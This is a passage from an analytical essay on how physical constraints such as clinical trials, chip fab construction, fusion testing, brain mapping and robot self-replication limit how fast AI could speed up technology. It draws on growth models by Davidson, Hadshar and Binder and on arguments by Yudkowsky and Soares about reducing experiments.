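Some delays come from rules that governments could change. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reviews the plan as well. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast, though her figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

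China also seems to be faster. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* puts the average time from a drug's first domestic trial approval to marketing approval at 7.2 years for drugs approved in 2023. The comparison with IQVIA's 10 years is rough because the two figures start from different points and cover different drugs.

Regulators have begun to adapt to AI, but mostly in how they handle its use. According to Roland, the FDA has issued draft guidance on AI in drug submissions, and Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer. Faster regulatory review alone would achieve little, since cutting it from 1.3 years to one month would only shorten a 10.5-year process to about 9.3 years, a 1.13× speed-up.

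Accepting more surrogate endpoints could save more time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogates, is about three years faster. Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. According to the study, the FDA relied on surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours.

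Establishing a surrogate endpoint can itself be slow. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process more than on scientific difficulty. AI could help combine and analyse old trial data if the companies holding it agree to share it.

Predicting trial results well enough to skip the trials is much further off. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes one system that ranks an approved drug above a failed one about 80 per cent of the time. But its most useful inputs include earlier trial results and the sponsor's track record, so it depends partly on the trials it would have to replace.

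If AI produces many more promising drugs, trials may also run short of patients. Recruitment is already slow, and trials of ten times as many lung fibrosis drugs would compete for the same patients. Drugs with larger effects would ease the shortage, because each trial would need fewer patients.

For a disease like lung fibrosis, clinical trials and review could conceivably take 27 months in total, less than a quarter of today's median. That includes three months for Phase I, three months of treatment in Phase II and 12 in Phase III, three months of recruitment for each of the two later phases, and three months for the final analysis and review. This estimate assumes almost no waiting between phases and a drug that works the first time.

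Ageing is the hardest case, because people live so long. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers test drugs much faster. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered six measures of patients' biological age, but nobody has shown that a drug that lowers these measures makes people live longer.

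## What slows technologies that need large plants or instruments?

A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, but hospitals already have most of the equipment it needs. Engineers developing a new kind of chip or a fusion reactor often have to build a plant before they can test their design. AI could speed up the design work a lot, but the plant would still take time to build, and engineers can learn some of what they need to know only once it is running.

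### From a chip design to a chip

Chip designers work almost entirely on computers. They describe a circuit in code, use software to turn the code into a layout of billions of transistors, and run simulations to find errors. AI already does parts of this work. In 2021 Google reported that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers weeks or months. Other chip designers disputed the comparison, but Google has used the system for several generations of its own AI chips.

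Faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing. A chip plant, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each layer needs several steps, such as coating, exposure to light and etching. At a typical one to one and a half days per layer, a wafer with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days. The fab can let an urgent wafer skip the queues between machines, but it still has to add the layers in order.

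Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and then needs two four-month manufacturing runs, because the first version has a fault. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the project would take 8 months instead of 32, a 4× speed-up. If the AI also found the fault before manufacturing, the project would take 4 months, an 8× speed-up. This second gain is plausible for logical errors, since chipmakers already use formal proofs to check some circuits. Faults that arise in manufacturing are harder to predict.

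Existing fabs could therefore be making chips with a better design within months. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that fabs could start printing a new design within weeks but would need about a year to make as many chips as the world already has.

### A new manufacturing process

Larger improvements often require a new process generation, a set of methods for making smaller or more efficient transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, introduces one about every three years. According to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's 3-nanometre process entered volume production in late 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The next, A14, should follow in 2028, and its chips should run 10 to 15 per cent faster than 2-nanometre chips at the same power.

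Each generation takes much longer than three years. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and ramping up production takes five to seven years. TSMC must therefore work on about two generations at once. It might be able to release generations more often by overlapping them further, but engineers design each one partly from what they learned making the last.

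AI could simulate new transistors and choose better experiments, but engineers still have to make test wafers. If a wafer takes three to four months to make, engineers can complete only three or four rounds of experiments a year. They partly avoid this limit by running a wafer through only the few steps they want to study.

Davidson and colleagues find reason for optimism in historical data suggesting that each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Chip research has therefore paid off extremely well even though fabs are slow. But that research included test wafers and instruments as well as thinking, and they acknowledge that the return on thinking alone would be lower.

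### How long a fab takes to build

Published figures for Taiwan and the United States differ a lot, partly because they start counting at different points.

| What the figure covers | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs | About 20 months for one very large fab | 38 months from permits and design to first wafers |
| Average from groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 | 654 days | 736 days |
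| Recent TSMC plans | 15 to 20 months from the announcement of a fab in Tainan | About four years from the start of construction in Texas |

Semiconductor Digest reports the Exyte figures, and TrendForce reports the averages from CSET's study of 635 fabs. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) describes the Tainan plan, which is for production in the first half of 2028. The Texas plan is a proposal that TSMC hasn't committed to.

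CSET found that American fabs took less than three months longer to build than Taiwanese ones, counting from the start of construction. Exyte also counts permits and design, and puts the gap at about 18 months. This suggests that much of the American delay comes before groundbreaking, though CSET's averages also include many older and smaller fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also attributes part of the delay to long permit reviews. Companies can pay for night shifts, but only governments can change the permit rules.

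According to Semiconductor Digest, building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, equivalent to about 10,000 people working full time for 20 months. The fab can hold 2,000 machines, with more than 50,000 connections in total to pipes, cables and other services. Robots might eventually do much of the building work.

Builders also have to finish the cleanroom before they can install the machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that TSMC has budgeted $14 billion for machines and other equipment, most of it for 2030, a year before production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to start moving machines into its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026. The company expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027.

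Electricity supply can also determine when a plant opens. TSMC considers power and water capacity when it chooses a site. A site without enough power may need a new transmission line, which requires its own permits and construction.

More money mostly lets chipmakers build more fabs at once, but it doesn't make any one fab much quicker to build. Between April and July 2026, TSMC raised its investment budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and by October it had nearly 20 fabs in progress. These will greatly increase the supply of chips, including those that AI research depends on. TSMC has partly avoided the wait for new fabs by converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips.

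### Learning by doing

According to SemiWiki, Wei says that building a fab takes two to three years and that ramping up production takes another one to two years after that. During the ramp, engineers find out why chips fail.

In a simple model, the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, the yield is only 2 per cent with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, but 45 per cent with 0.1. To reduce defects that much, engineers have to process wafers, trace the defects to particular machines or steps, and fix them. AI could speed up the tracing, but a fault that affects one wafer in a thousand probably won't show up in the first hundred.

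Economists call the fall in costs that comes with production experience learning by doing. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled. The *n*th unit then costs *C* × *n*^(−*b*), where *C* is the cost of the first. If costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling, roughly as they have for solar panels, *b* is about 0.32 and halving the cost takes about 8.6 times as many units. A company that has made a million panels would need to reach 8.6 million to halve its costs, which a few large factories can do quickly. At the same rate, an industry that has built ten power stations would need to build 76 more.

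This calculation probably overstates how much knowledge comes only from building. Research usually continues while production grows, so some of the savings that Wright's formula attributes to production may come from research, which AI could speed up. Building more also doesn't guarantee lower costs. French and American nuclear reactors became more expensive over time, partly because designs and safety rules kept changing.

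Companies can also apply what they learn at the first plant to others. TSMC starts each new generation in Taiwan because increasing production requires close work with its researchers there. Its first Arizona fab later used an established process and achieved yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*.

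### Fusion

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. The most common design is the tokamak, which uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring.

AI has already controlled real plasmas. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator and then used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, where it held the plasma in several shapes. Two years later, a team led from Princeton used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds in advance and steer away from it. Well-prepared controllers could save a lot of time on a working machine by wasting fewer experiments, but both teams needed an existing tokamak and its past data.

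Simulation also lets engineers design a power plant before its prototype runs. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), an American company, announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of its planned plant, ARC, while it was still building its test reactor, SPARC.

The untested part is a plasma that mostly heats itself. In the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma as heat. If *Q* is the fusion energy divided by the external heating energy, the plasma supplies *Q*/(*Q* + 5) of its own heat. The highest known *Q* in a tokamak is 0.67, which the JET machine reached in 1997, when the plasma supplied about 12 per cent of its own heat. At a *Q* of 10 it would supply 67 per cent. Simulations of a plasma that mostly heats itself rely on measurements from plasmas that behaved differently, so they could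 be wrong in ways that only a new machine would reveal.

The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, is the only machine that has so far produced net fusion energy (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog). But in its first success, in 2022, the lasers used about a hundred times as much energy in electricity as the fusion released.

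Wall materials are another unknown. Fusion releases fast neutrons that gradually damage the reactor's walls, and no existing source produces enough of them to reproduce years of operation. Testing a wall for two years of use takes two years at the real rate of exposure. Power plants will also have to make their own tritium from lithium, which nobody has done at that scale.

| Project | What it should demonstrate | State in late 2026 | Target |
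|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, Massachusetts | *Q* above 1 in a tokamak | Nearly complete | Switch-on in 2027 |
| Orion, Washington state | Electricity for Microsoft | Under construction | 2028 |
| Pacific Fusion, New Mexico | More fusion energy than the machine stores | Ground broken in August | 2030 |
| ARC, Virginia | About 400 megawatts for the grid | Company ordering magnet tape | Early 2030s |
| ITER, France | *Q* of 10 | Under construction | Deuterium–tritium operation in 2039, on its 2024 schedule |

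The SPARC and ARC dates come from Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028* describes Orion, which Helion is building. All the private dates are the companies' own targets, and such targets have slipped before. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems originally hoped to run SPARC in 2025.

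Pacific Fusion's schedule gives a rough idea of how much time faster design could save. The company started in 2023, broke ground three years later and hopes to reach its goal about four years after that. If AI had eliminated the first three years, the project would take about four years instead of seven, a speed-up of 1.75×. Faster design alone would save less than this, because part of the three years must have gone on raising money and finding a site.

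Companies with enough money can save time by ordering parts before they know whether they need them. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has ordered about twice as much superconducting tape for ARC as SPARC contains, before SPARC has run. This avoids a wait for tape later if SPARC behaves as expected, but some of the parts may be wrong if it doesn't. Investors can also fund several reactor designs at once, so that one failure doesn't hold up the whole field. But if engineers need SPARC's results to fix a flaw in ARC, they have to build the machines one after the other.

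### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Building one requires a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and enough information about how its cells behave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on both.

To map the wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice in enough detail to see the synapses, where neurons connect. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Electron microscopes, the usual instruments, reveal little about the molecules that determine a synapse's strength, so an emulation would probably need further imaging.

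| Brain | Largest volume mapped at this detail |
|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly | The whole brain, about 0.04 mm³ and 140,000 neurons |
| Mouse | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain, with people still checking the tracing |
| Human | About 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked |

AI has made the tracing much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The latest software cuts important errors by a factor of ten or more, so checking a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it. If the two costs are equal, making the checking free would only halve their total.

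At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. These are probably underestimates at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of young fish. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust also estimated that a first mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars and take a decade or more. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron to about 12 cents.

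Scanning is slow, but more microscopes can share the work. Imaging the cubic millimetre of mouse brain took five or six electron microscopes about six months, or roughly three microscope-years. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of about 440 mm³ would take 1,300 microscope-years, so 100 microscopes could finish in 13 years and 1,000 in little more than one. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times as large and would take the same 1,000 microscopes about 3,600 years. Scanning one would therefore require much faster imaging as well as more money. One candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. Researchers have used it to image whole mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, though not yet in as much detail.

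Recording a living brain is harder to speed up. A preserved brain can be stored for years before it is imaged, but an animal's brain activity happens once, so every neuron that matters has to be in view at the time. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each cell. In mice, the best methods reach about a million neurons, little more than 1 per cent of the brain, and are too slow to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to prevent recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

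Researchers may be able to avoid most of that recording by learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They could work out the rules in flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply them to a mouse connectome. A model built from the fly's wiring provides some support. Its predictions matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming, even though it treated every neuron as silent until stimulated. But feeding and grooming are simple behaviours with well-studied circuits, and nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

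Computing power is less of an obstacle for simplified brain models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which a few of today's AI chips could supply together. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and AI labour could probably speed up the early work considerably. Researchers would still need new recordings to test whether an emulated mouse brain behaves like the original.

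## Could robots that build robots remove the physical bottleneck?

Building a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, and biologists still do fiddly, one-off experiments by hand. Robots that could do both kinds of work cheaply would help almost every field with a physical bottleneck. Materials scientists could make more samples, fusion companies could build several reactors at once, and brain researchers could run a thousand microscopes instead of six.

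Using robots only to replace construction workers would save relatively little. At $30 to $60 an hour, construction labour for a chip plant costs roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, while TSMC has budgeted $14 billion for machines and other equipment at its proposed Texas site. The big savings would come if robots also made the machines, the parts for the machines and the steel for the parts. Robots that could do all of that could also make more robots. This might lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly as robots and automated factories build more of themselves.

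### What robots can do in late 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body (*Press Releases*, 2026). At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so they suit a car plant much better than an exploratory laboratory.

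Humanoid robots, which can walk between workstations built for people, are far rarer. The IFR's first count found that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many buyers wanted them for collecting AI training data rather than for productive work, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026).

Sales have since grown quickly, but estimates differ. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 for the same period, and a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The two research firms expect 50,000 to 60,000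 for the whole year, about a tenth of the number of industrial robots factories install each year.

Most figures on how well humanoids work come from their makers, and even these are low. The Chinese company UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30 to 50 per cent of a human worker's productivity, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. A person has to change the robot's hands between tasks. At a trade fair in May, a reporter timed a sewing-factory robot from Aitu and found that it took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. Aitu's chief executive put its efficiency at 20 to 30 per cent of a person's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

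Robots can do better on a single repetitive task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu says its robots succeed 97 per cent of the time at separating pieces of one type of fabric. At ten seconds a piece, that would still mean a failure every five or six minutes. The company's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

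### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides an industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

The first stage needs no better robots. AI systems would watch workers through phone cameras, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

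| Source of the gain | Rough factor |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× |
| More manual workers, as AI takes over office jobs | 2× |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. This looks too high without a lot of new equipment, because a factory whose machines are already busy can't double its output by doubling its staff. The factor of three also assumes that AI could make an average firm as productive as a top one. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is more cautious in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, citing research that traces only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants to management, research, computing and education. The rest reflects things like pricing, location and measurement error.

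In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of automated factories could make all the parts and machines needed for more robots and factories, though a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale. Smaller things generally reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines could double their number.

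### How long would robots take to double?

Davidson and Hadshar's first method asks how long factories would take to produce as much equipment as they contain. Their note says that American manufacturing produced $2.6bn of value in 2022 with $5.4bn of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since Binder's *AI industrial takeoff part 1* uses official data to put all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the ratio:

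5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If every new factory started work immediately, growth would compound and doubling would take about 1.4 years. In practice, complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also ignores the cost of labour, roughly half the total, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. They think better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is about a year or less.

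The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on, and this omission is harder to fix. Power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, so counting them would lengthen the estimate.

Their second method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

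That price is based on the robot's maker spreading the cost of its factory over many years. If the factory normally pays for itself over ten years but the number of robots has to double in one, that part of the cost rises tenfold. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also cost far more, if it were possible at all. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Free AI design and management might then halve it, which again gives about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first, and in one of their closing lines they write "a few years" instead of one.

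Current robots would take much longer. A $100,000 robot with 30 to 50 per cent of a worker's productivity and the same long hours would do $36,000 to $60,000 of work a year and pay for itself in 20 to 33 months. People would also have to do all the tasks it couldn't.

Growth could speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become half as expensive and the growth rate doubles. They had no trustworthy data for robots, so they took this range from other industries. If each halving in cost takes three doublings, which is close to the rate for solar panels, and the first doubling takes a year, nine doublings would take 5¼ years instead of nine.

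### Binder's input–output model

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the mines and power stations in its analysis by using input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

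An invented economy with only two industries shows how the method works.

| Yearly output | Used up in making it | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of machines | $25 of electricity | $100 |
| $25 of electricity | Nothing | $100 |

This economy has $200 of equipment and makes $100 of machines a year. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, $20 of the new machines replace it and $80 is left to expand both industries. The stock grows by 40 per cent a year, from $200 to $280 to $392, so it almost doubles in two years. If people took $60 of the $80 for their own use, it would grow by only 10 per cent a year and take about seven years to double.

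For many industries, the equation is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, table *A* gives the materials and energy used up, table *D* gives the equipment that wears out, and table *K* gives the equipment that has to be in place. The growth rate *g* is the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together.

Binder solves this for about 400 industries using American data from 2017, after replacing workers with robots and computers. He assumes no new technology except artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. In his model, an automated economy grows faster mainly because it reinvests more of its output. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no workers to run extra factories.

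| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Machines run almost round the clock, no building delays | About 10 months |
| The same, with building delays and costlier mining and energy | About 14 months |
| Machines run for their current hours, no building delays | About 15 months |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | Just over 2 years |
| Economy reinvests only half its output | 20 months |

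Binder writes in the 2026 essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his technical figures suggest that it would add nearly a year to the doubling time. Even then, the economy would grow far faster than any large economy ever has. His results for other rich countries are similar.

Building delays matter more the faster an economy grows. If equipment would grow at a rate *a* with no delay, and new equipment takes *L* years to start work, the actual rate *g* satisfies

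*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

If *a* is 0.8, the doubling time is about 10 months with no construction delay, 17 months with a one-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. So slow construction limits the explosion much as slow experiments limit research. When delays are long, making the machines more productive helps only a little.

### A slower start

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. According to Binder, if AGI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

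The first doubling is slower because the two-industry economy starts with few machine factories. Suppose it has $100 of power stations but only $10 of machine factories, because most of its electricity goes to homes. Its factories can make $10 of machines a year. If we ignore wear and the factories' own use of power, the quickest way to double the electricity supply is to spend three years enlarging the factories from $10 to $80, and then 15 months building power stations. The next doubling takes only about 27 months because the factories are already larger.

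In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder repeats the calculation with 71 industries and different assumptions. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to start work, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. The number of robots in his model passes 20 million in about the fourth year. He compares this with Epoch AI's separate estimate that suppliers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

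Researchers might even be worse off at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would temporarily raise the prices of physical goods. Laboratories that needed new instruments would have to compete with robot factories for the same parts.

### From AGI to capable robots

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks.

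This is good evidence that clumsy hardware under skilled control can do a lot of useful work, but weaker evidence that it can do the work cheaply. As Binder himself says, remote control was worth the trouble only when a person couldn't be there. UBTech's robots still need better power management and more durable joints for continuous use. Davidson and Hadshar note that companies have far less data on physical tasks than on office work. AI has proved difficult theorems, while humanoids in factories are still mostly slower than people, so AI's physical abilities seem likely to lag its intellectual ones by at least a few years.

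Binder replies that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether the explosion happens, but those years would matter a lot to a biologist whose AI already designs experiments faster than people can run them.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the input–output model assumes full automation and so can't be evidence that full automation is coming.

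### Missing tasks

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because the people doing the other 19 could switch to that one. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects someone to have automated the remaining task by then.

The reply works well for tasks most people can learn quickly, but less well if the missing task is repairing the machines that make advanced chips, since few people can do that and training more takes years. One commenter on Binder's first technical post suspects that chipmaking will be the bottleneck because it is complex and its plants take a long time to build. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that investors can make up for long delays by building more plants at once. He admits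 that he hasn't studied chips in detail, and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry in his data.

A model by Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones discussed earlier) and Tonetti gives a very different result. Automation still accelerates growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. People keep doing some tasks and improve slowly at them, and these weak links hold back the rest. The numbers are very preliminary, partly because ChatGPT supplied the estimates of how fast automation proceeds.

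The two models are compatible. Jones and Tonetti assume automation spreads gradually, while Binder starts after it is complete. They mainly disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and economic data can't settle that.

### Permits, energy and old data

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because companies could move to a more permissive state or country, and a government that refused the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. Forethought says his estimate of annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is more plausible for the cost of complying with rules than for the delays they cause. His data come from a regulated economy, so they already include much of the compliance cost, but some of his faster estimates assume that permits take no time.

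How much permits slow growth depends on how officials process them. If each permit takes two years, companies that foresee the boom can apply two years early. If an agency can process only a fixed number each year, an economy that doubles annually will soon hit the limit. Governments could use AI to process applications faster, though they might not want to.

According to Binder, energy constraints would slow growth but not stop it. Building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil. Without fossil fuels, at today's production costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one. Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of battery storage wouldn't make solar power reliable, so solar might cost more than his first estimate implies.

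Binder repeated the calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and found that the older economies could have grown more than twice as fast, because their factories used more workers and less machinery. Robots would make labour cheap again, so some of the old methods would become attractive. Binder combines older methods with changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and factories without offices, and calculates doubling times of four to eight months.

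These tables record averages in dollars, which is a bigger weakness than the date. They show how much machinery an industry owns, but not whether its suppliers could double their output of a particular valve or lens. Leontief's steel forecast is reassuring, but it covered five years of ordinary growth, and nobody has tested the method on an economy that doubles in a year.

### What more robots can't speed up

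Cheap robots would greatly increase throughput. They could build more laboratories, work through the night and prepare samples that now wait for a technician. They could also remove some latency, such as the days a plate spends in a queue or the extra months construction takes because crews stop work at night.

Robots that build robots wouldn't make cells divide or mice age any faster. If they doubled a country's laboratory space every year, researchers could run eight times as many mouse ageing studies after three years, but each would take as long as before.

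Binder acknowledges that robots can't eliminate some delays, including biological growth cycles, the setting of concrete and the time a chip plant needs to raise its yield. In an industrial economy, some of these delays can overlap. For example, builders can pour a thousand foundations on the same day. Experimenters can also run tests at the same time, but only when no test depends on another's result.

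## Could reasoning replace experiments and bring nanotechnology early?

Robots can't shorten a test that has to wait for cells to divide, but better reasoning might make some tests unnecessary and let researchers learn more from the rest. This would lower *n*, the number of rounds, in the formula *n* × *L*.

How far *n* can fall matters especially for atomically precise manufacturing, or building objects by placing atoms or molecules in specified positions. Nobody has yet achieved this strong form of nanotechnology. Some writers expect a superhuman AI to develop it very quickly, starting from proteins ordered by post. Others expect it to come after a huge expansion of industry.

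### Ways to need fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for reasoning in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They accept that waiting for experiments would slow down even a very fast thinker, but they argue that such a thinker could find ways to wait less:

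- find the answer in observations that somebody has already made;
- replace a slow test with a faster one, or with many quick, less reliable ones;
- run several tests at once and untangle the mixed results by computation;
- build better equipment, such as one bacterium that makes every candidate drug;
- design a device that works whichever hypothesis is true, and skip the test.

Testing compounds in mixtures can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. A biologist can give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The effective compound's number has a 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and a 0 for each that doesn't. Ten tests in a single round can therefore replace a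 thousand, as long as the compounds don't interfere with one another.

Repeating a cheap test also improves accuracy only if the runs' errors are at least partly independent. If a test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 21 independent runs is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if the test measures a drug's effect in mice and the drug affects people differently, all 21 runs will probably give the same wrong answer.

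Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget. Improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. The project is a good example of researchers working on their own bottleneck, but it is a favourable case because laboratories could sequence different stretches of DNA at the same time. Even so, it took 13 years instead of the planned 15.

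Designing for every possible outcome works best when there are few of them. When engineers launched an atomic clock on a GPS test satellite in 1977, some people still doubted that it would run fast by the amount Einstein's theory predicted. So the engineers included a correction they could switch on from the ground, and they needed it. With ten such uncertainties that affected one another, they might have had to plan for 1,024 combinations.

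### How much do existing data contain?

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story, Yudkowsky imagines a world full of Einsteins that receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and works out that universe's physics from a handful of them. He thinks real scientists use only a tiny fraction of the information in their observations. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He grants that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty bits could pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a picture contains millions of bits.

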